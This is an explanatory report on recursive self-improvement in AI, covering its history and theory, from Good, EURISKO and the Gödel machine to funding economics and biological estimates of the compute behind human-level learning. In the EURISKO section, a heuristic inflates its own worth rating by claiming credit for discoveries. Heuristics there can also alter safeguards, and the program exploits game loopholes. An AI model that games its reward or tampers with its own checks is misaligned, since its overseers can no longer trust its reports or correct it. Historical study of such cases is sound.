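# Why self-improving AI was hard to fund, and whether enough computing power yields human-level learning

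## What self-improving AI means, and the two claims in dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, with or without people involved. The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in a 1965 article imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that the machine could design better machines than people can, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The phrase now means very rapid growth in AI capability from AI improving AI. Some economists use it only for growth that, in a model, reaches infinity in finite time.

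For decades after 1965, people who wanted to build AI that improves itself found little funding. Some of them argued that a general learning system, given enough computing power, would eventually learn as well as a person and then speed up its own development. This claim about how learning works is separate from the question of whether anyone will pay to test it, and the evidence on both has changed a great deal.

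### Training, loss and compute

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic involving adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) has billions of parameters or more. Training sets their values by having the network predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a stretch of text. A training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over trillions of tokens. The average prediction error is called the loss.

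Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them roughly one addition or multiplication. Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter. Working backward through the network to find the adjustments takes about twice as many again, according to *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for methods of studying scale. That makes six in all, and gives the standard approximation that appears in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026):

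C ≈ 6 × N × T

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters in use and T the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest known training run in the key findings of Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, is Elon Musk's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or some eighty times as much. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. According to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data center of the time could have repeated the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, more than twenty times in a month.

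Better methods can substitute for compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when that compute halves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data or experience. It matters because human-level learning means learning new tasks about as well as a person does from comparable experience. A system that matches people on a thousand tasks after far more practice than any person gets may still lack human-level learning.

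A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or compute. The scaling hypothesis is the much bolder claim that simple learning systems become generally intelligent when they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. The hypothesis could be false even if a scaling law predicted loss perfectly, because we can't tell from a forecast of average error which abilities a model will have.

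### Four things called self-improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that researchers use "self-improvement" for very different kinds of work. Four of these are relevant to this report.

**A program that rewrites its own code.** The strictest version is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may change any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it alongside the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI", a system whose changes to itself improve both its performance at tasks and its ability to improve further. Formal proof is a severe requirement. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that a Gödel machine needs complete knowledge of itself and is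 constrained by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what any such system can prove. Related present-day systems don't need such a proof. A language model can edit its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround it) and keep an edit that raises its score on a test, while its parameters stay the same.

**A model can train on its own outputs.** In the method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the attempts that worked, and the model trains on those before starting again. DeepMind's AlphaZero similarly reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games. Such training takes more computation per token than the formula above suggests. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts eight or more operations per parameter for one common kind of reinforcement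 learning (training by reward), because the model must first generate the text it learns from. The filter is the weak point because most writing has no clear test of success, as a game of Go does. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that with naive repeated training on its own data, a model stops improving and can even get worse.

**AI that does AI research.** In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers, such as writing training code, running experiments or helping design chips. Their work benefits a successor. This is the sense closest to Good's. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, Good described a feedback process in technology, and that process can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centers together, so no single program has to rewrite itself.

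**Open-ended search.** Here a search keeps generating new variants and new problems with no fixed final target, much as biological evolution does. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give an exact definition that depends on an observer, who watches a system's products and tries to predict the next ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

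- Novelty: for every future product T there is a later one, T′, that is harder to predict from the same history, so that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: more history always helps, so that ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing static fails on novelty, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the set to unrelated channels at random, it fails on learnability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, passes both tests because people could improve by studying it, and its later versions still beat them. Hughes and colleagues also describe AdA, an agent that trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month, so a search can be open-ended for a while and then stop producing anything new.

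*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates the thing that changes from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and applies the changes. A better agent is not automatically a better improver. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) adds that, to count as self-improving, a system must keep its modifications and use the revised version for further improvement. This excludes a model that corrects a draft but does not retain the correction.

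The Gödel machine is designed to meet both requirements. AI research meets them when a new model helps build the next one and contributes more than its predecessor did. Training a model on its own outputs provides only partial feedback, because the improved model supplies better examples but the training procedure usually stays the same. Open-ended search need not improve the process that produces the improvements at all. AlphaGo played against increasingly strong earlier versions of itself, but it learned from those games by a method its designers had fixed in advance.

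Most published work falls well short of the full loop. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed describe improving a system against a fixed outside measure, typically with people auditing the results. Systems that also revise their own standard of "better" were rare. However, the survey could cover only published work, and the most advanced work may never be published.

### Claim A: enough compute, then self-improvement

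The philosopher David Chalmers put Good's argument into numbered premises, so that an opponent would have to say which one to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, has human-level AI leading to AI above the human level, and that to AI far above it, each step "absent defeaters". Defeaters are things such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention that keep intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others. The claim about compute can take the same form:

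1. There is a learning method general enough for any task that people learn, and its results improve as its compute grows.
2. Some finite amount of compute, together with data that exists or that the system can gather, brings such a system to human-level learning.
3. People can build that much computing capacity, and will use it for this.
4. A system with human-level learning can do AI research at least as well as the people who made it.
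5. Each improvement it finds helps it find others, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding them.

Therefore a general learning system with enough compute reaches human-level learning and then speeds up its own development.

All five premises are at least partly empirical. With unlimited compute, the first two would be fairly safe to accept. Genewein and colleagues describe an ideal learner, Universal AI, as theoretically well understood, but no physical computer could run it in full. The dispute is about affordable amounts of compute and existing methods. In 2010, Chalmers did not think anyone had come close to the right algorithms. On that view, software was the biggest bottleneck, and hardware trends were a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive. Data is another concern, because models have been growing faster than the supply of new human text.

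Whether human-level learning would enable AI to do research depends on what research requires. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but lags well behind them at choosing goals. A skeptic can answer that choosing goals is what matters most. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. This reply is persuasive for the years between major ideas, but less so if further progress depends on an idea as important as the Transformer, the network design that current leading models use.

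Good's "unquestionably" depends on the last premise, and a calculation that Chalmers takes from Yudkowsky shows the problem. Suppose designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and AI designers then run on the faster machines. The next doubling takes one year, the next six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But this assumes that every doubling takes the same work. If each took twice the work of the one before, doublings would come every two years indefinitely. If each took three times the work, the gaps would lengthen to three years, then four and a half. Yudkowsky later treated the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the central question about an intelligence explosion.

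Economists express such returns as elasticities, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent change in one input. They use elasticities to study whether AI progress could keep speeding up while people, chips and other outside inputs stay constant, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this happens when a one percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further gains by more than one percent. Research may also hit a compute bottleneck, where more AI labour adds little because experiments have to wait for chips. Good's conclusion can therefore fail even if AI does all the research.

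Claim A makes a conceptual assumption that intelligence is a single quantity on which systems can be compared. Chalmers grants this for the sake of argument. If the assumption is wrong, AI might improve quickly at tuning algorithms and far more slowly at everything else.

### Claim B: few will pay for it

The second claim concerns money and people:

1. Building a self-improving system takes more money and labour than its enthusiasts can supply themselves.
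2. Those who have the money pay for results that they can see or sell within a few years.
3. A self-improving system produces no such results until it works.
4. Most people able to fund or build one doubt that it can work, or do not want it to.

Therefore few will pay for self-improving AI, and few will pursue it.

Each premise is empirical and can be true in one decade and false in another. Chalmers offers some support for the fourth premise in the period before 2010. Good's article was little appreciated when it appeared, and later discussion took place mainly on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops outside the universities. Chalmers suspected that the idea's speculative flavour put academics off. The third premise is the most vulnerable, because it fails as soon as a system earns money before it is fully developed, for instance by writing code for paying customers.

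Claim B, if true, can keep claim A from being tested. If nobody pays for the compute in premise 3 of claim A, we can't learn from the outcome whether a general learner would have worked. A long period without self-improving machines is therefore weak evidence against claim A if claim B was true during that period.

### The position in December 2026

In 2026 investors put billions of dollars into companies founded to build self-improving AI. AI also does a growing share of AI research. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, though people still chose the research directions. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated at least a 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Whether the process sustains itself is in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues estimated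 in September that the feedback was still too weak for that, though apparently strengthening. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement could fizzle out fairly quickly or that AI progress could continue to accelerate.

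## 1965 to 2018: self-improving designs with few backers

Between Good's 1965 article and 2018, few researchers published designs for AI that improves itself, and fewer built one. The designs ranged from a working program that edited its own rules of thumb to a machine described only in mathematics. Governments funded some of this work, but venture capitalists funded little of it.

### EURISKO

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, finished a program called AM (Automated Mathematician) that explored mathematics without a fixed goal. It started with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining and judging them. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to examine extreme cases, which led it to numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. After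 about 200 discoveries the program began to produce useless concepts, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets no longer suited the number theory AM had reached. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown likewise traced AM's limits to its inability to find new heuristics for new fields.

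Lenat's remedy was EURISKO, which stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a record with labelled slots for its conditions, its actions and a score for its worth. This let heuristics operate on other heuristics. Lenat describes one case in his 1983 article *EURISKO*. A heuristic called H12 had worked many times, and another heuristic recommended generalizing anything that successful. A third then replaced the "and" between H12's preliminary conditions with "or". The new version appeared relevant far more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of these, which became permanent, barred making that replacement in any heuristic's conditions.

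EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship had about fifty adjustable features and a fleet could have up to a hundred ships, so nobody could try every combination. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a reasonable starting fleet. EURISKO then simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into design rules that guided its next changes. This took 1,300 hours of computing. Most human entrants brought about twenty large ships with one enormous gun each. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981 and, after the organizers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. The organizers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments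 if he won a third time.

Lenat credited the first victory 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to EURISKO. Each morning he had read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He acknowledged that the program had mostly found loopholes. In the game, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Most of what we know about the program's contribution comes from Lenat, although a forum post, *Found*, reports that AM's source code, and possibly EURISKO's, turned up in public archives after his death.

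EURISKO was much worse at improving itself than at improving fleets. Lenat had made its control code modifiable so that it could improve itself, but he reported that its changes to that code always produced bugs. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached almost the maximum worth rating, though all it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. Because heuristics could alter any safeguard in the code, Lenat had to prevent them from modifying a small part of the program. In mathematics, EURISKO produced 11 valuable new heuristics in 500 hours of running, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

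Lenat attributed this to the length of the code. A small change to a short piece of code often produces something meaningful, and AM had benefited because mathematical functions are short in LISP, the language it used. Heuristics could run to more than a page, and small changes nearly always ruined them. Lenat split them into increasingly specialized slots until the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful variants began to appear again. EURISKO could also propose new slots, but its progress still depended heavily on a person reorganizing its knowledge.

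Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, reached a related conclusion at MIT after partly rebuilding both programs. A discovery program keeps going only if it can use its new concepts to form more. AM had moved from sets to numbers with a heuristic that recognized a few built-in patterns. It used the heuristic only once, because the heuristic couldn't work on the numbers it had produced. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, reported that Lenat had still not gotten EURISKO to devise good heuristics for itself by 1985. Lenat had by then started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing it down.

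### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, removed the guesswork by requiring proof. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and, running beside it, a program that searches for proofs. A rewrite then happens in five steps:

1. The designer supplies axioms describing the hardware, the starting software, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function u, typically the expected sum of future rewards.
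2. The searcher tries out "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs line by line. Their instructions allow only axioms, valid inferences and direct readings of the machine's own state, so no false step can enter a proof.
3. A proof technique also proposes a replacement program.
4. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem": u(switch to the replacement at time t) > u(keep searching).
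5. If it is, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of better rewrites that the searcher might find later. The proof therefore has to show that switching now is worth more than continuing to search, whereas a simple hill climber would accept any improvement. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, provided the axioms are consistent. But the guarantee is relative to those axioms and to the original search method. A machine with false axioms about its environment could prove that a harmful change was useful.

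In practice, the cost of finding proofs is a bigger obstacle than the limits that Gödel's theorems set. The searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to their starting probability. If the language has K instructions, a technique w of length l(w) has probability

P(w) = K^(−l(w))

and the search takes about 1/P(w) times as long as running that technique alone. Suppose there are 50 instructions and the shortest technique that works has 20 of them. Then 1/P(w) is 50^20, or about 10^34. A computer that performed 10^18 steps a second would need some 300 million years for every step the technique takes. Computer scientists call such a search optimal because the factor doesn't grow with the difficulty of the theorem, but a constant that large makes it useless.

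Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its own searcher and so reduce the constant, which earlier universal search methods could not do. However, the original searcher must find the first proof that a rewrite is useful, before the constant has been reduced. Designers could help by adding useful theorems as axioms, and his article ends by asking which ones to add. Nobody turned the design into a practical machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a paper on AI that designs optimization methods, says a feasible implementation remained elusive until agents built on large language models arrived. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with experimental tests.

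### Seed AI and AI-generating algorithms

Yudkowsky's seed AI would need no proof of each change and would begin well below human ability overall. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) traces the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's writing of 2001. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small donation-funded nonprofit, and published a long description of the mental faculties a seed AI would need. Nobody built one, partly for lack of money and partly because Yudkowsky came to believe that such a system would be extremely dangerous unless its makers first learned to give it safe goals. The institute turned to that problem instead.

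The computer scientist Jeff Clune made a proposal closer to ordinary machine learning in 2019. Most researchers, Clune argued, were trying to discover the components of intelligence one at a time, and were leaving to somebody else the enormous job of putting them together. An AI-generating algorithm would learn to produce general AI by itself. Clune's model was biological evolution, a simple process that eventually produced human minds. The proposal had three pillars:

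- A search over architectures, the designs of neural networks, replaces human designers.
- A second search finds the learning algorithms by which those networks improve with experience.
- The system generates its own training environments, so that there is always something new and useful to learn.

The third pillar is the open-ended part. All three take a lot of computing power, because one trial of a learning algorithm can mean training a whole network and the search needs many trials. Clune was working at Uber when he asked researchers to put more effort into this approach, and Uber closed its AI laboratory the following year. *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* uses "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing. Clune has since co-founded a company to build it.

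### Solomonoff's model of growth

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of prediction, had meanwhile worked out how fast AI might grow after it reached human level. Solomonoff let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 would buy one whole community's worth of them in a year at starting prices. Then:

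dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation gives the number of artificial researchers that the budget adds. In the second, those researchers make computing cheaper, at a rate proportional to their number. Solomonoff set A at (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double x every four years, roughly the trend of the time. Dividing the second equation by the first gives x in terms of c, and putting that back into the first gives:

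dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Because of the square, once c is large, a community twice as large grows about four times as fast, compared with twice as fast in exponential growth. As a result, c reaches infinity at a finite date even though R never changes.

Solomonoff's example used a budget of $10 million a year. He guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 in 2025. He generously estimated that the whole community was equal to ten thousand such machines, which would cost $100 million at the 2025 price, so R is 0.1. Solving the equation gives the path below. The last column shows what the same money would buy if the artificial researchers did nothing to lower prices.

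| Years after the start | Size of community (c) | Without the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 3.7 |

The two paths are hard to tell apart for the first five years. With feedback, the equation reaches infinity at the end of year 11, and the community passes 100 times its starting size about six weeks before that. A budget ten times larger shortens the 11-year wait only to about four and a half years, and one ten times smaller lengthens it to about 21 years.

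Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. Even that prediction depends on A staying constant, which is the same assumption of equal work per doubling that Yudkowsky makes in his calculation. The model also leaves out factories and experiments. Ord credits Solomonoff with an early version of counting AI as research labour, as economists now do, but points out that growth can reach infinity only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks toward zero. It is hard to see how the time needed to manufacture computers could shrink that far.

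The model's ten million dollars a year is a small sum, but the model starts only once human-level machines exist. Solomonoff thought that reaching them required a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take 1 to 50 years. Funders would have had to pay for that work without knowing how long it would take.

### Who paid

EURISKO was well supported for its time. Lenat thanked the US Office of Naval Research, the Defense Department's research agency ARPA, and Xerox, whose computers ran the program. Schmidhuber, whose group worked in Switzerland and Germany, had a Swiss research grant that supported closely related work by Marcus Hutter. Even so, Schmidhuber wrote that there had been little work on self-improving machines outside his own laboratories.

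Funding for AI in general collapsed twice, in periods later called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and British support shrank. In the same decade, ARPA moved its money toward projects with direct military uses. The second collapse came in the late 1980s, when expert systems, which were programs that applied a large store of rules about one field, disappointed buyers and the market for the specialized computers that ran them failed.

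Self-improving AI was short of people even during the boom between the AI winters, so the winters do not fully explain the shortage. Solomonoff complained in 1985 that too few researchers were working on general theory, and that the commercial success of expert systems had drawn many of the brightest graduate students into industrial applications.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general AI. Hassabis has said in interviews that they needed an investor who liked very ambitious ideas, and decided to approach Peter Thiel, who helped fund the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on such subjects. Hassabis spoke at the 2010 summit, met Thiel at a party at Thiel's house and talked to him about chess instead of the company. That led to a proper meeting, and Thiel's venture firm invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported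 £400 million, soon after the company had shown a program that learned Atari games from the screen.

Most investors were not looking for another DeepMind. Six technology investors discussed "Investing in General AI" at a 2018 conference in Prague, Futurism reported in *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*. They agreed that venture capitalists want to make a profit within five to ten years. Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe said investors pay only "when they see the end of the tunnel", which in AI was very far off. Gazdik also compared investors to sheep because they follow other investors and wait for somebody to make the first big move. Tak Lo of the startup accelerator Zeroth.ai liked general AI "as an intellectual", but less as an investor.

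The panel proposed government funding, which carries no deadline for satisfying shareholders, but nobody had a concrete plan for spending it. Some panelists suggested giving the money to private managers such as themselves, a suggestion Futurism advised readers to treat with skepticism.

### Why a fund would say no

A venture fund can turn down a project that would be excellent for society without making any mistake. Economists have understood the general reason since Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow wrote about basic research around 1960: whoever pays for a discovery collects only part of its benefits. The distant payoff of general AI adds to the problem. To a backer, the present value of a project is

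p × s × V / (1 + r)^T

where p is the chance of success, s the share of the benefits the backer collects, V their total value, r the yearly return the backer requires and T the number of years until they arrive.

A hypothetical project costs $100 million today and has a 5 percent chance of producing benefits, net of any harm, worth $100 billion in 20 years. Society as a whole receives all the benefits, so at a discount rate of 3 percent the project is worth about $2.8 billion to society, or 28 times its cost. If rivals copy the results and users keep much of the gain, a fund might collect only 10 percent of the benefits. If the fund also requires a return of 15 percent a year, the project is worth about $31 million to it, which is less than the project costs, so it declines to invest.

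The fund turns the project down because the effects of the delay and of the leakage of benefits to others multiply. Either obstacle alone would still leave the project worth funding. If the fund could keep all the benefits, the project would be worth about $305 million to it despite the 20-year wait. If it kept only 10 percent but the benefits came after 8 years, the project would be worth about $163 million.

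The example leaves out that a fund can sell its stake before the machine works, to a later investor who expects success. DeepMind's backers did this when Google bought the company less than four years after its founding. But the early investor has to believe that a buyer will appear. When every fund waits for the others to go first, there is nobody to sell to, so Gazdik's sheep can make a long project unfundable even if each of them privately thinks it is promising.

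### Were the investors simply right?

Investors may have stayed away simply because the designs did not work. With the other numbers in the same formula unchanged, the fund needs at least a 16 percent chance of success to break even, while society breaks even at about 0.2 percent. Declining was therefore a market failure if a design's chances lay between those figures, and the right decision for everybody if they were below 0.2 percent.

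The Gödel machine in its original form probably belongs in the last group. Its search needs so much computation that a thousand times more money would have brought it almost no closer to working. Seed AI never reached a stage where anyone could test it.

EURISKO is more informative because Lenat did get money to continue. He came to believe that it lacked common sense, so he started Cyc, in which people would enter this knowledge by hand until the system could learn by reading and run its own experiments. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, put the work done by the mid-1990s at a person-century. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the eventual total at $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat repeatedly predicted never came. This self-improvement project had funding for decades and still failed. That is evidence that these designs needed more than money,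 though Cyc tested only the approach of starting from handwritten knowledge.

Later systems made tested self-modification practical by using large language models, which none of the early designs would have produced. An investor who rejected those designs on technical grounds was therefore mostly right about them.

The panel in Prague made the broader claim that general AI as a field was too far away to repay a private investor. That now looks wrong. By 2026, within the ten years the panelists allowed, investors were putting billions of dollars into self-improving AI, and DeepMind's backers had profited from an attempt at general AI that was far from finished. The lack of money is also weak evidence about whether Clune's approach could work, since nobody had yet run all three pillars together on a large scale.

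## 1988 to 2022: estimates of the compute that human-level learning needs

To test whether a general learning system can reach human level, researchers need to know roughly how much compute is enough. The human brain is the only known example of human-level learning, so most estimates start from biology. The simplest ones count the calculations a brain performs each second. Later ones also count the calculations that went into teaching or evolving it.

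### From the retina to the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec published an early estimate in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and revised it ten years later. He started from the retina because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, counted in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second:

1. A human retina sends the brain about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second.
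2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching a retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The third step is the weakest, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful calculation per cubic centimeter as the retina. Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one thousandth would have been just as plausible. The estimate also kept rising.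 Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that it was 10^12 in the 1970s and 10^13 in the 1988 book, which scaled up from the retina by number of neurons instead of volume.

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second) before 2030, and that forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 80 trillion operations a second. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec expected machines to start rivaling human intelligence later, by 2050.

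Moravec also argued that a lack of money kept AI programs on slow computers. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, yet a typical AI program still had only about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's brain. Funding fell while the number of research groups grew, so laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. At 1 MIPS, the 1,300 hours that EURISKO spent on its war game come to about 5 × 10^12 instructions. By Moravec's estimate, a brain does that much computing in a twentieth of a second. We can therefore infer little from the failures of early self-improving programs about what such programs could do with far more compute. Chess programs did get the best machines, because computer companies wanted the publicity, and those programs reached the level of the world champion. However, their methods were of little use for anything else.

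In the mid-1970s Moravec thought an Apollo-scale project could match the brain in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, by linking a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. Nobody funded it. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were already fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. By 1998 the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure for the brain, but he saw no sense in using a $20 million machine to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". His own paper contains a good reply to this objection, which is that a learned program can be copied, so a company could train it once on a very large computer and then install it in any number of small ones.

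### General methods and finite budgets

More compute helps only if the method can use it. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers had repeatedly chosen methods that couldn't, and he gave examples from four fields. Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game and lost to massive search. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, but the winning methods also learned from self-play. In the 1970s, speech researchers who used their knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. In computer vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed features.

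Sutton's explanation is that a research project lasts only a few years, during which the available compute hardly changes, so built-in knowledge looks like the best way to improve results. Over a longer period, compute becomes far cheaper, and search and learning benefit most. Built-in knowledge can get in the way by making a method more complicated and harder to scale up. Sutton concluded that designers should build in only the methods for making discoveries. Clune made a similar case for AI-generating algorithms in the same year.

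The four fields all favor Sutton's side because a program can easily find out whether it won the game or recognized the word. Much of what people learn comes without such a clear signal. Vision networks of the time also still used some human knowledge, in the form of a built-in assumption, called convolution, that an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. More importantly, the essay ranks methods without giving the amount of compute any of them needs.

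Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical design from 2000, is about as general as a learner can be, but no computer can run it. At each moment it considers every computer program that would reproduce all its observations so far. It gives a program of n bits the weight 2^(−n), so simpler explanations count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. There are infinitely many such programs, and there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish. Hutter also described a version that considers only programs up to n bits long and gives each a time limit, but the computation needed at each step grows as 2^n. A limit of 200 bits, or 25 bytes, allows about 10^60 programs. Approximations that sample a few possibilities have learned small games such as a simplified Pac-Man.

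AIXI is a serious objection to any argument that a learning method will succeed with enough compute just because it is general. It satisfies the first premise of claim A, that a general learning method exists whose results improve with compute, but fails the second at any budget people could ever afford. The best answer to this objection is the brain, which learns a very wide range of tasks on something like 10^14 or 10^15 operations a second. So a general method that runs on a practical amount of compute exists, though it doesn't follow that anybody has found it. Neural networks are the leading candidate, and fitted scaling laws are one way to measure how quickly they improve.

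### Cotra's biological anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) made the most detailed attempt to estimate the compute needed for training. Its author, Ajeya Cotra, was then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, with the methods of 2020. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP a second, ten times Moravec's. She assumed that a transformative model would need ten times more than the brain to run, or 10^16 FLOP a second, because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones. She then used several "anchors", biological quantities that might indicate how much compute training needs.

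**The lifetime anchor** bases its estimate of training compute on the computation a brain performs as a person grows up and learns. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand. One reason was that existing systems learned from far more experience than a person gets: GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, had practiced for 10,000 lifetimes. Another was that evolution may have given babies useful expectations about faces, objects and language. The resulting median estimate is 10^27 FLOP.

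**The neural-network anchors** keep the brain's size but assume that a model learns as inefficiently as the networks of 2020. Cotra's formula is:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience. P is its number of parameters, which Cotra put at about 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples, with K and α taken from studies of existing networks (α is about 0.8). H is the "effective horizon", roughly how much experience it takes to tell how well the model did on one example. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second. Learning to master complicated new skills over months might have a horizon of a year or more, because each attempt to learn a skill would count as a single example.

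Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and made three versions. The medium one has a typical horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Her median for it corresponds to some 10^14 examples, one for every three parameters:

10^16 × 32,000 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

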